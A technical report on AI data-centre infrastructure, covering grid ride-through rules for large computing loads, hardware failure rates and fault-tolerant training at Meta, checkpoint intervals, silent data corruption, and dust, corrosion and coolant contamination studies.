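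The chips can also smooth their own demand by limiting how quickly power rises at the start of a calculation and by continuing to draw power for a while after it ends. The first can slow the work slightly, and the second wastes electricity. Nvidia also added energy storage to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, and said in 2025 that the combined system could cut peak grid demand by up to 30%.

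Software can fill the pauses with unneeded calculations. Suppose a 100 MW cluster drops to 50 MW for a fifth of the time. Filling the gaps would use an extra 10 MW on average, or about $7 million of electricity a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. The hardware costs around $760 million a year at Colossus 2's prices, so this would add about 1%. It would also increase demand on a grid already short of power.

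For ride-through, an operator can remove the dip counter or adjust a UPS so that the load returns promptly after a fault. Savalia warns that some equipment needs new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and that part of the existing fleet cannot comply at all. Operators would also have to install fault recorders, share their settings with grid planners and test sites by raising and lowering the voltage 10% while the computers run. He gives no dollar figures. The main risk for an operator is that a disturbance reaches further into the building and stops expensive hardware that the old settings would have protected.

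### The rules by late 2026

Texas acted first, when its utility commission approved ride-through requirements on 9 July 2026. They took effect on 1 August. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) explains that the Texas rules exempt sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, as well as some with earlier connection agreements. Full enforcement for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage begins only in 2028. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) wrote in November that the first sites built to the standard were about to start operating. He presents this as proof that firm rules need not slow development, but he runs an energy company, ON.energy, and the sites had not yet faced a real fault.

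PJM filed its own proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate electricity, on 16 November. The details below come from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, and may differ from the filed version. It covers sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
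|---|---|
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The draft lets a site draw less power during a deep voltage dip, so its batteries can still protect the computers. The site must return to at least 90% of its previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It may not disconnect based only on a count of dips. If equipment limitations make a counter necessary, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. A site that met these terms would have stayed connected throughout the 2024 sequence, which had six dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than 0.07 seconds.

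Unlike the Texas rule, PJM's draft also covers existing sites, which would have to comply by November 2027 or within a year of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM is considering extensions, which may be necessary if Savalia is right about older equipment. It also plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast data centres may change their demand. These limits could address swings in demand during training and the return of load after a fault, which a requirement to stay connected would not solve.

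National rules are further behind. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026) and issued an alert with essential actions in May 2026. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). This phase was designed to cover connection requirements and technical data. NERC expects to set minimum ride-through levels in 2027.

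### Unused power and the risk of refusal

A grid connection has to carry a site's highest demand, even if that peak lasts only a second. If a 1 GW training site averages 80% of its peak, 200 MW of its contracted power goes unused on average. At the 200 watts per agent calculated earlier, that would be enough for a million agents. Smoothing demand can free some of this capacity by lowering the peak, but dummy calculations use it up without doing useful work.

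Poor ride-through can also make it harder for a site to get a grid connection. When a site's settings are in doubt, Texas planners assume that it will disconnect if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not return during the simulated event. This assumption increases the loss of load in the study, so the site may need more grid equipment before it can connect. An operator can avoid this by documenting better performance. Under PJM's draft, sites would have to comply to connect and operate. An existing site that threatens grid stability would have 90 days to comply, or less if PJM considers the danger urgent.

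Grid operators may also ask data centres to use less power during a shortage. On 2 July 2026, PJM warned large customers in parts of its territory that they might have to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM never gave the order, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation. Less than three weeks later, data centres in Virginia switched to backup generators without being asked.

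The terms of planned curtailment remain unsettled. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that in October FERC approved a registry of large customers but rejected PJM's plan to let some connect without matching new generation, provided they agreed to cut demand before emergencies. FERC objected that the plan interfered with states' powers over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes new services that PJM proposed in November, including a non-firm option. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that curtailment terms differ between regions, so a developer may have to choose between an earlier connection and more reliable power.

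For an AI company, these problems mostly mean added costs and delays. Batteries and better controls can remove much of the disturbance, and backup generators can keep a site running through some curtailments. Like slow grid connections, these problems affect frontier training most, because inference can use sites smaller than 50 MW, below the threshold in PJM's draft and the proposed national standards.

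## Meta's training clusters: how often the hardware fails

A large training job runs for weeks on thousands of accelerators, and on the biggest clusters some part fails every few hours or even minutes. Meta, which trains the Llama models, has published failure records from two such jobs. The records show how much computing time was lost to failures, and why the loss rises steeply with the size of the job.

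### Interruptions in two large jobs

In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100 systems, that is 3.8 failures per 1,000 servers a day. The true rate was somewhat higher if Meta used fewer GPUs for part of that time.

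In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 40% below the Llama 3 rate. Because it was twice as large as the Llama 3 job, it still stopped about nine times a day, or once every two and a half hours. But it spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, so the average interruption used up only five to eight minutes.

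Meta attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The counts by cause add up to 678:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
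| Numerical faults and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state disks | 30 | 4.4% |
| All others | 20 | 2.9% |

PCIe connects a server's processor to its GPUs, disks and network cards. A communication timeout means that a GPU waited too long for data from the others, which can have many causes. The plainly physical categories add up to only about 65%, so Meta's 78% must include some ambiguous ones, such as timeouts or reboots. The cooling system caused two interruptions. The table has no row for dust or corrosion, and any damage they did would appear under the part that failed.

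The main cause of failures changes as engineers fix old problems and new ones appear. Faulty GPU computation once ranked first at Meta, but fell to fourth after Meta addressed specific faults and began removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. PCIe faults had been negligible before this job. Some of them came from a firmware bug that left disks unable to accept new data, and Meta can fix that bug without replacing hardware.

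### Failure rates on other clusters

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs in 63 servers. The cluster had 17 recorded failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8, so the cluster may have been no less reliable than Llama 3's. Lablup also counted 23 training runs that ended abnormally, which would give a rate of about 7, but operators had stopped some of those runs.

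Very new hardware can fail much more often. *SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) reports 5.5 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 accelerators of a type still early in its life. Per accelerator, that is about twelve times the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Half of the failures in jobs on more than 1,440 of these accelerators came within 2.7 hours. The SIGMA team then began testing servers before assigning them to jobs and replacing faulty ones automatically. Within months, some runs on 2,048 accelerators lasted more than 79 hours.

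*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its main analysis, which covers 206 servers with A40 and A100 GPUs, found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. This seems to contradict Meta's finding about memory, but the two systems had fairly similar rates of memory faults. Delta logged about 0.9 memory faults per 1,000 servers a day, excluding one type that came almost entirely from a single GPU, while memory faults stopped Meta's job about 0.5 times per 1,000 servers a day. Delta's other GPU hardware and links logged about 30 errors per 1,000 servers a day, but some of those errors did not stop a job. The comparison is also rough because most of Delta's servers hold four GPUs, while Meta's hold eight. Delta's servers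 were available 99.5% of the time, which is a better guide to its reliability than the error counts.

On Delta and on Lablup's cluster, a few bad machines caused a large share of the problems. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases where a server was left out of a large job, often because operators suspected it was slow. Operators can therefore make a cluster much more reliable by finding and removing the worst machines, which may explain part of Meta's improvement since Llama 3.

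### Why one fault stops the whole job

In training, each group of accelerators processes its own share of the data and calculates gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. At the end of each step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest job, the accelerators add their gradients together and all apply the same correction. No accelerator can start the next step until it has the complete sum. If one fails, the others wait, and in ordinary synchronised training the whole job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

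A part can also hold up the job without failing completely. If a damaged link halves the speed of one accelerator's connection, every other accelerator must wait for it at each step. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite a figure of 72 minutes for the average slowdown caused by network congestion. Such faults raise no alarm, so they may last much longer than a crash that automated systems detect at once. Spreading network traffic over many paths reduces the delay. In slides by Rabinovitsj, of Meta, a failed link doubles the time a data exchange takes on a traditional network but adds only a third on a network that spreads its traffic this way.

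Because any server can stop the job, the failure rates of all the servers add up. If they fail independently and at the same average rate:

**job mean time to failure = server mean time to failure ÷ number of servers**

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, one server runs for about 435 days between interruptions. A job on 100,000 GPUs uses 12,500 servers, so it would have about 29 interruptions a day, one every 50 minutes. The other records give shorter times:

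| Basis | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Time between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes one failure per 50,000 hours of H100 operation, which also gives one failure every half hour for 100,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 record shows one per 51,000 GPU-hours, so the two estimates are effectively the same. The longer interval of 50 minutes comes from Meta's later job, which had a lower failure rate.

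Salpekar and colleagues don't say why Meta's own figure of 18 minutes implies almost three times the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, and they call the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs extra layers of network switches, and newly installed hardware may also fail more often. Until Meta publishes a longer record at this scale, 18 to 50 minutes is a reasonable range.

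Ferrero and colleagues cite another estimate, in which network links alone would cause a failure in less than half an hour. It assumes that each link lasts five years on average, which for 100,000 links would mean about 55 failures a day. At the rates in Meta's table, network faults would stop a job of that size only once or twice a day, or about four times if every communication timeout were also a network fault. The assumed five years is therefore far too short for equipment like Meta's.

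The 1/N rule is only approximate. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* reports that jobs on 1,024 GPUs in Meta's older research clusters had a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours. It also gives 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072, but these are projections. They follow the rule, but applying the same failure rate to 1,024 GPUs gives about 29 hours, more than three times the observed figure.

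### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent saves take time away from training, while infrequent saves mean that a failure destroys more work. If a job saves at regular intervals, the share of time it spends saving is the save time divided by the interval. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so the share of work it destroys is half the interval divided by the mean time to failure. The sum of the two is smallest when:

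**interval ≈ √(2 × save time × mean time to failure)**

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule. The table works it out for a job on 100,000 GPUs, using Meta's lower failure rate and its higher one:

| Mean time to failure | Save time | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 50 minutes | 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
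| 18 minutes | 10 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 14% |

Faster saves therefore help in two ways, because each one takes less time and the job can save more often. On a small cluster, how often the job saves matters much less. Lablup's saves took 18 to 32 seconds, and its runs ended abnormally once every 56 hours on average. Its engineers at first saved every 134 minutes, three times the best interval, and lost only 2.2% of their time as a result.

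Epoch AI argues that keeping checkpoints in GPU memory, which avoids slow writes to disk, would allow training on more than a million GPUs. But the table leaves out the time needed to restart, which faster saves don't reduce. At Meta's scale, restarting is the larger problem. It takes up to 10 minutes with about 98,000 GPUs, even after Meta's engineers worked to shorten it. Just setting up the connections between the GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, and the first step after a restart can take several minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) are left for training. The real share would be lower, because this calculation ignores the work lost since the last checkpoint.

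Some restarts also need human help. Lablup's system tried to restart failed jobs automatically in 12 cases and succeeded in four. Most of the other attempts failed because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix, and one job failed 30 times in a row. When automatic recovery worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery, partly because nobody had to respond at night.

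### Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues' answer is to let most of the cluster keep training while a small part recovers. They call the method Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism. It divides the cluster into replicas, each with a complete copy of the model, and treats a replica as the unit that can fail. In their largest test, 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s were spread over four buildings. Recovery works as follows:

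1. At the end of each step, every GPU exchanges gradients with the GPUs in the same position in the other replicas. If one doesn't answer within 60 seconds, the others treat its replica as failed.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its own GPUs completed the exchange. If they did, it applies the correction and moves on. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The survivors drop the failed replica from the exchange and continue with 11 replicas. Ordinary processors manage the connections, because GPUs are poor at this kind of decision-making, while the GPUs still move the data.
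4. Meanwhile, the system replaces the faulty server and restarts the failed replica, which takes about 10 minutes.
5. The returning replica copies the current model from the healthy ones while they train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the sum unchanged. It then applies the same correction as the others, and all 12 replicas hold identical models.

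The method cuts the time the whole cluster is stopped after each failure from 10 minutes to about 3. For another 7 minutes, the cluster runs with 11 of its 12 replicas. With a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time rises from 44% to 80%. At the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for chips at Colossus, the difference for 100,000 chips would be worth about $140 million a month. With a failure every 50 minutes, effective training time would rise from 80% to 93%.

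The 80% figure is calculated from a single test, and it appears to include improvements that Meta has not yet tested at full scale. In the test, the failure stopped training for about three minutes, and another 100 seconds were lost when the replica returned. Half of those three minutes came from a bug and from software that smooths the cluster's power demand, which reacted badly to the sudden stop. Meta has found fixes for both. Without these fixes, the effective time would have been about 72%.

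Missing replicas might also harm the model, because some steps then use less data than others. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models and found no lasting difference in quality, even when three replicas were missing for thousands of steps. Salpekar and colleagues admit the result may not hold at full scale, where almost nobody can afford to run the same training twice for comparison.

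If a job stops completely at every failure, failures would eventually limit its size. With a 10-minute restart and Meta's higher failure rate, an ordinary synchronised job would make no progress at around 180,000 GPUs, because the next failure would arrive, on average, as soon as the restart ended. Colossus 2 already has about 440,000 accelerators, though xAI need not use them all in one job. By the same calculation, the limit for Meta's new method is about 600,000 GPUs. Faster detection would raise that limit, since 60 seconds of the three-minute stall are spent waiting for an answer. Epoch AI's million-GPU job would need a better method, a lower failure rate, or both.

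Individual faults also disrupt more work on newer hardware. Nvidia's older servers tightly link eight GPUs, and its GB200 racks link 72. This speeds up large training jobs, but a job that divides each layer of the model among 64 linked GPUs may lose all 64 when one fails. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, calculate that such a job can lose nearly 10% of its output when 0.1% of GPUs have failed. They propose letting a damaged group continue with its remaining GPUs, which cut the loss to 3% or less in simulations. Neither Meta's table nor Lablup's cluster includes these larger groups, so their records may understate how much work failures disrupt on current hardware.

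### Why running agents lose less

Agents that run on a trained model don't need to exchange gradients, so if a copy of the model fits on one server, a fault stops only the agents on that server. At Meta's rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days, an agent's server has about a 0.2% chance of failing in 24 hours. A training job on 12,500 servers would stop about 29 times in the same period.

The gigawatt site in the earlier illustration has 417,000 accelerators, or about 52,000 eight-GPU servers, and would have about 120 failures a day. If each failure took a server out of service for four days, in line with the three to five days Arfeen and colleagues assume for hardware repairs, fewer than 1% of the servers would be down at any time. This is well within the 3% downtime in the illustration, as long as technicians keep replacing broken parts.

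Recovery is also simpler because a model's weights don't change during inference, so the operator doesn't need checkpoints and can load the same weights on another machine. The text an agent has read and written is small enough to keep in the server's main memory. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Huawei that uses this text to rebuild the cache on a healthy chip, so the agent can continue from its last token. If the agent has a long history, the system has to process all of it again, but it doesn't have to regenerate the agent's answers.

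Large shared models weaken this advantage. Many of today's biggest models are mixtures of experts, which split much of the model into specialised blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Operators spread the experts over many chips, and every chip serves many users. DeepSeek V3, for example, needed at least 320 GPUs to generate tokens in its original deployment. One failed chip can halt such a system. Restarting the same model on 80 of Huawei's chips takes 83 seconds. ReviveMoE cuts this to about 10 seconds by using spare copies of the lost experts and keeping everything that still works. If there are no spare copies, the system can run without the lost experts. In tests, DeepSeek V3 lost very little accuracy when 1 in 32 experts was missing.

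These stops interrupt many agents at once but take up little time in total. At Meta's rate, a 320-GPU system would fail about once every 11 days. At the higher rate Li and colleagues cite, it would fail about once a day, and an 83-second restart would take up only 0.1% of the time. Hardware failures therefore limit the training of new frontier models far more than they limit the number of agents that can run on existing ones.

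### Silent data corruption

Some faults are harder to notice than a crash. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip gives a wrong result without raising an error, and the computer continues using that result. Slides from the chip conference Hot Chips (2024) call such faults "disturbingly common, and sometimes unreproducible".

Meta traced the 37 interruptions from numerical faults in its 32,000-GPU job to seven servers. Some of these faults produced results that were not valid numbers, which stopped the calculation. Others showed up only when Meta evaluated the partly trained model. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped to values above 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took several hours to several days, whereas automation handled many of the other failures.

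Meta now also looks for such servers directly. It runs the same short training job several times, with settings that should always give identical results, and compares the saved models. A server whose result differs is suspect. Meta has to switch off some optimisations that speed up training, so it uses the test as a periodic check rather than during normal operation. The test can still miss faults that appear only occasionally.

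These faults could matter more than crashes during long unattended work. An agent can resume from its last token after a crash, but it may write a wrong result into a program or calculation and build on it for hours. A person reading each answer may notice an absurd one, but an agent working alone has to catch the error itself. Testing finished code would reveal some of these errors, and running important calculations on two different servers would reveal more, at twice the cost.

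The average risk to a single agent is probably small. Seven servers are about 0.2% of the 4,000 in Meta's job, and they produced only 37 interruptions over what must have been about ten weeks. But in the gigawatt illustration, the same share of bad servers would be running about 8,600 of the 4.9 million agents until someone found and removed the servers. The rate at which silent errors affect agents' work is unknown, because Meta's figures come from training and cover only the faults it detected.

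## Dust and corrosive air: studies in Dallas and by Berkeley Lab

Every data centre takes in some outside air, which carries dust, salt and corrosive gases. These can damage electronics, but the damage is hard to see in failure records such as Meta's. Engineers began to worry more after 2006, when a European ban on lead in solder led manufacturers to use more silver, which sulphur corrodes. Operators were also starting to cool servers with outside air to save electricity. Researchers in Texas tested this kind of cooling on 120 servers in an industrial part of Dallas, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measured corrosion in 21 working data centres.

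### How dust and gases damage hardware

Most dust is harmless, according to *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers*, a 2009 white paper from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Dust that does cause trouble often blocks airflow. It collects in filters and on heat sinks, the metal fins that carry heat away from a chip, so the fans have to work harder or the chip runs hotter. Fibres from cardboard and paper can do this too, so ASHRAE advises operators to unpack new equipment outside the computer room.

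The most common conductive particles in data centres are zinc whiskers, thin metal hairs that grow on the zinc coating under some raised-floor tiles and can reach 1–2 mm. When someone lifts a tile or pulls a cable, whiskers can break off and blow into a server, where they may short-circuit parts that run at more than about 25 volts. To find them, a technician stands a tile on its edge in dim light, shines a torch across the underside and looks for specks that twinkle. If there are any, the operator has to replace the affected tiles and hire professional cleaners.

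Salt damages circuit boards when it absorbs enough water from the air to dissolve. Each kind of salt or dust does this above a certain humidity, called its deliquescent relative humidity. The resulting liquid conducts electricity between neighbouring metal tracks on the board. Metal dissolves from one track, moves through the liquid as charged atoms and builds up on the other track in branching threads. A thread that crosses the gap causes a short circuit.

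A 1993 study of dust from around the world found that leakage current rose exponentially with humidity. On that basis, ASHRAE recommends keeping relative humidity below about 60%. In a 2022 review, *Effects of Gaseous and Particulate Contaminants on Information Technology Equipment Reliability*, Saini, Shah and colleagues warn that dust containing chloride can form a conducting film at only 40%. Strong winds can carry sea salt, which contains chloride, 10 km or more inland.

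Sulphur gases corrode copper and silver. On copper they form copper sulphide, which can spread over the surface of the board until it short-circuits two tracks, a process called creep corrosion. On silver, the gases break the circuit. Many tiny resistors have silver contacts under a protective layer. Muller explains in *RoHS*, a paper named after the European rules on lead, how temperature changes open cracks in this layer and let the gas in. The silver sulphide that forms takes up more room than the silver did, which widens the cracks and lets in more gas, until no silver is left to carry the current.

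Drier air does not reliably prevent creep corrosion. Muller cites tests in which some silver-finished boards developed it at 15% humidity. An operator in polluted air therefore needs chemical filters, which are expensive, or boards with a more resistant finish.

### ASHRAE's limits and the two figures for silver

ASHRAE recommends that data centres keep dust within Class 8 of ISO 14644-1, an international standard for clean air. Class 8 allows up to 3.52 million particles of 0.5 micrometres or more per cubic metre, of which up to 29,300 may be 5 micrometres or more. Ordinary filters can usually achieve this. ASHRAE recommends filters rated MERV 8 for air that circulates in the room and MERV 11 or 13 for air from outside, where a higher rating means the filter catches a larger share of particles. Sites that cool with outside air have to choose filters to suit local conditions.

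Gases are harder to judge, because some are much more corrosive together than alone. Sulphur dioxide, for example, does little to copper or silver until it meets nitrogen dioxide or ozone. Operators therefore measure the corrosion itself. They leave small strips of copper and silver, called coupons, in front of a rack for a month, and a laboratory measures the thickness of the film that has formed, in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. ASHRAE advises doing this twice a year. The current levels come from a standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA):

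| Level | Copper, Å a month | Silver, Å a month | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, mild | Under 300 | Under 200 | Corrosion does not affect reliability |
| G2, moderate | Under 1,000 | Under 1,000 | Corrosion may affect reliability |
| G3, harsh | Under 2,000 | Under 2,000 | Corrosive attack is very likely |
| GX, severe | 2,000 or more | 2,000 or more | Only specially designed equipment survives |

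The silver limit is 300 Å in some documents and 200 Å in others because it has changed. ISA's original 1985 standard covered only copper. In a 2009 white paper, ASHRAE added silver with the same 300 Å limit as copper, but said the choice needed more research. The database company Teradata repeats an ASHRAE guideline that sets silver at 200 Å but cites the 1985 standard, so ASHRAE had probably lowered the figure before ISA revised its standard in 2013. The revision made silver a required measurement, and the metal with the worse result now determines a site's level. Server manuals such as Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications* also use 200 Å.

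The lower limit comes from a two-year survey of data centres with and without corrosion failures. According to Purafil's *ISA Environmental Classifications*, the two groups' silver results did not overlap, but their copper results did. Saini and colleagues describe the survey as unpublished, so it is hard to check. Purafil also sells the coupons and the filters.

An older IBM survey, reported in ASHRAE's white paper, fits these findings less well. It covered 31 data centres, all with corrosion failures. Thirty met the copper limit of 300 Å, so copper measurements alone would have flagged only one. Eight met a silver limit of 300 Å, and four would have met a limit of 200 Å. Silver is clearly the better warning sign, but failures can still occur below 200 Å.

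Manufacturers can also refuse warranty claims from operators who don't meet the limits. Some of the limits may be stricter than necessary. ASHRAE's *Controlling Data Centers’ Air Pollution, Environmental Control to Ensure Equipment, Systems Reliability* (2020) describes laboratory tests of copper and silver in mixtures of five gases. At 21 °C and 50% humidity, copper corroded significantly only when the mixture contained chlorine, and silver only when it contained hydrogen sulphide. At 80% humidity, copper corroded in every mixture. The researchers suggest that sites with little corrosion could allow 70% humidity at 18–21 °C, which would save cooling energy. They based their gas concentrations on outdoor air because they found too few measurements from inside data centres.

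### The Dallas experiment

*Experimental Description of Information Technology Equipment Reliability Exposed to a Data Center* (Awe, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports on a small modular data centre that ran in Dallas in 2014 and 2015. It held 120 HP servers in four racks. Its cooling unit drew in outside air through a MERV 11 filter and, in hot weather, cooled the air by evaporating water.

Two copper coupons showed 102 and 122 Å of corrosion after 30 days, well within the mild level. Two silver coupons showed 233 and 363 Å, which put the site in G2, the moderate level. This rating is based on only one month of exposure, and the silver results averaged 298 Å, which would just have met ASHRAE's 2009 limit.

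The cooling unit ran for 6,232 hours (about 260 days), including 3,622 hours of free-air cooling. Conditions inside were often hotter or more humid than ASHRAE recommends, and in June and July 2015 some readings were outside even the widest range it allows. Two of the seven power distribution units, which supply electricity to the servers in a rack, failed in November 2015. Both were in the hot aisle, where the servers blow out warm air. Awe and colleagues found burnt insulation and a rusty screw, and suspect that moisture had condensed there. They say corrosion did not cause the failures, presumably meaning corrosion by polluting gases. The servers had some dust on their fans and heat sinks but no significant corrosion, and none failed.

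This result is encouraging, but the test was small. Even with no failures among 120 servers, the true failure rate over such a period could be as high as 2.5%. The researchers used donated equipment and had not thoroughly checked its condition first. Two authors worked for Mestex, a maker of cooling equipment.

The experiment is also weak evidence about the short interruptions that matter in AI training. At the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 120 servers would have had about 70 interruptions in 260 days. However, Meta's machines were much more complex, and Meta counted every fault that stopped the job, whereas the Dallas result covers servers that broke down.

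### Berkeley Lab's survey

Berkeley Lab studied more sites for a shorter time. For *Air Corrosivity in U.S. Outdoor-Air-Cooled Data Centers* (2011), Coles, Han and colleagues placed coupons for 30 days in 19 US data centres and two in India. Nine of the sites used outside air for cooling.

At most sites, copper corroded by an average of 125–200 Å a month and silver by 140–350 Å. Copper rates were similar with and without outside air. The median silver rate was also about the same, but silver rates varied more at sites with outside air. One such site had silver rates of 1,500–4,600 Å a month, which would put it in the two worst levels of today's standard, yet its operator reported no unusual failures.

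Coles and colleagues concluded that most US operators "need not be concerned" about corrosive gases. They did not test dust in their survey, but relied on earlier studies, which had found that common filters control it.

The coupons were imprecise. Han, Coles and colleagues calculated in a separate paper on the survey, *Corrosion coupons may not be useful for predicting data center equipment failure rates*, that two coupons in the same data centre had a 20–30% chance of differing by more than a factor of two. They also kept four coupons in sealed bags, and the highest silver result from these was more than five times the lowest. A site with a true silver rate near 200 Å could therefore be classed as either G1 or G2 by chance, and this may have happened at the Dallas site.

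The survey covers only one season and is too small to rule out problems at particular sites. No operator supplied failure counts, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2011) reported in slides that the team could not find data centres with failures from corrosion. The survey is good evidence that the air in most US data centres is fairly mild, but it can't show how much corrosion a server will tolerate.

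A 2009 ASHRAE white paper reported a recent rise in hardware failures at data centres with a lot of sulphur in the air. Han and colleagues objected that there was little quantitative evidence of this, and that a casual reading of the paper could alarm US operators unnecessarily. Ten years after the lead ban, Muller wrote that failure rates were still higher than before it, although manufacturers had made their boards more robust. Muller works for Purafil, and the white paper's contributors came from hardware manufacturers, which have to pay for repairs under warranty.

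Location explains much of the disagreement. ASHRAE itself wrote that most data centres should have no failures from contamination. Coles and colleagues knew of corrosion failures only in developing countries or near unusually large sources of corrosive gas. Muller is mainly concerned with polluted regions of China, India and South-East Asia, where many suppliers have their factories. He reports that workers at a chip assembly plant in Bangkok routinely threw away the outer layers of a roll of metal chip frames because the silver had turned black overnight. Some parts may therefore already be corroded when they reach a clean data centre in Texas.

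The size of the effect is still unknown. IBM surveyed only sites with failures, and Berkeley Lab's team could not find any. To measure it, researchers would need to pick data centres at random and record corrosion and failures for several years. Saini and colleagues still found too little data of this kind in 2022.

### Coolant and optical connectors at AI sites

In an AI data centre, unlike the ones in these studies, liquid removes much of the heat. An air-cooled rack of 25 kW needs about 6,200 cubic metres of air an hour if the air warms by 12 °C. At the Class 8 limit, this air could carry 180 million particles of 5 micrometres or more into the rack every hour. A GB200 rack at 144 kW would need almost six times as much air if it were cooled by air alone, but slightly less than the 25 kW rack if liquid removed 85% of its heat. Liquid cooling therefore greatly reduces the dust that reaches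 each accelerator, but the rack still needs filtered air.

The coolant has to be clean too. It flows through metal plates on top of the chips, and grit, corrosion products or bacteria can block the plates' channels, which are a fraction of a millimetre wide. Operators filter the liquid, add chemicals that slow corrosion and bacterial growth, and test samples. Poor maintenance can do far more damage in a liquid-cooled building, because contaminated coolant can reach every rack on the same loop, while a dusty heat sink affects one chip or server.

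Large clusters also depend on optical links, which carry data as light through glass fibres. Single-mode fibre, common on longer links, carries the light in a core only about 9 micrometres wide. A 5-micrometre speck on the end of the fibre can block or scatter much of that light, and Class 8 air may contain 29,300 particles of that size or larger per cubic metre. Air that is clean enough for circuit boards is therefore not clean enough for open connectors, so technicians keep caps on unused connectors and inspect and clean the ends before plugging them in.

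A dirty optical connector may keep working, but the receiver gets less light and makes more errors. The equipment can correct some of these, but if there are too many, it has to resend data or drop the link. A network with three layers of switches has roughly three links per accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could have 300,000 links, with 600,000 ends to keep clean. If one end in 10,000 were dirty enough to cause problems, 60 links would need attention.

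Meta's records give a rough upper limit on the time lost to dirty connectors. If network faults accounted for an average share of the time that its 32,000-GPU job lost to interruptions, they took up 0.2–0.3% of the job's total time, and dirt can account for only part of that. Adding every communication timeout raises the figure to 0.7% at most. These figures leave out links that slowed the job without stopping it, so the time lost to dirty connectors could be higher.

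### What it costs to keep hardware clean

Filters are cheap compared with accelerators. In the gigawatt illustration, the computers use 833 MW. If air removes 15% of that heat, the site must move about 8,600 cubic metres of air a second, which requires about 9,000 standard filters. Changing all of them every month at $100 each, including labour, would cost about $11 million a year. The hardware costs around $6.3 billion a year at Colossus 2's prices, so even this extravagant schedule would add less than 0.2% to the hardware cost.

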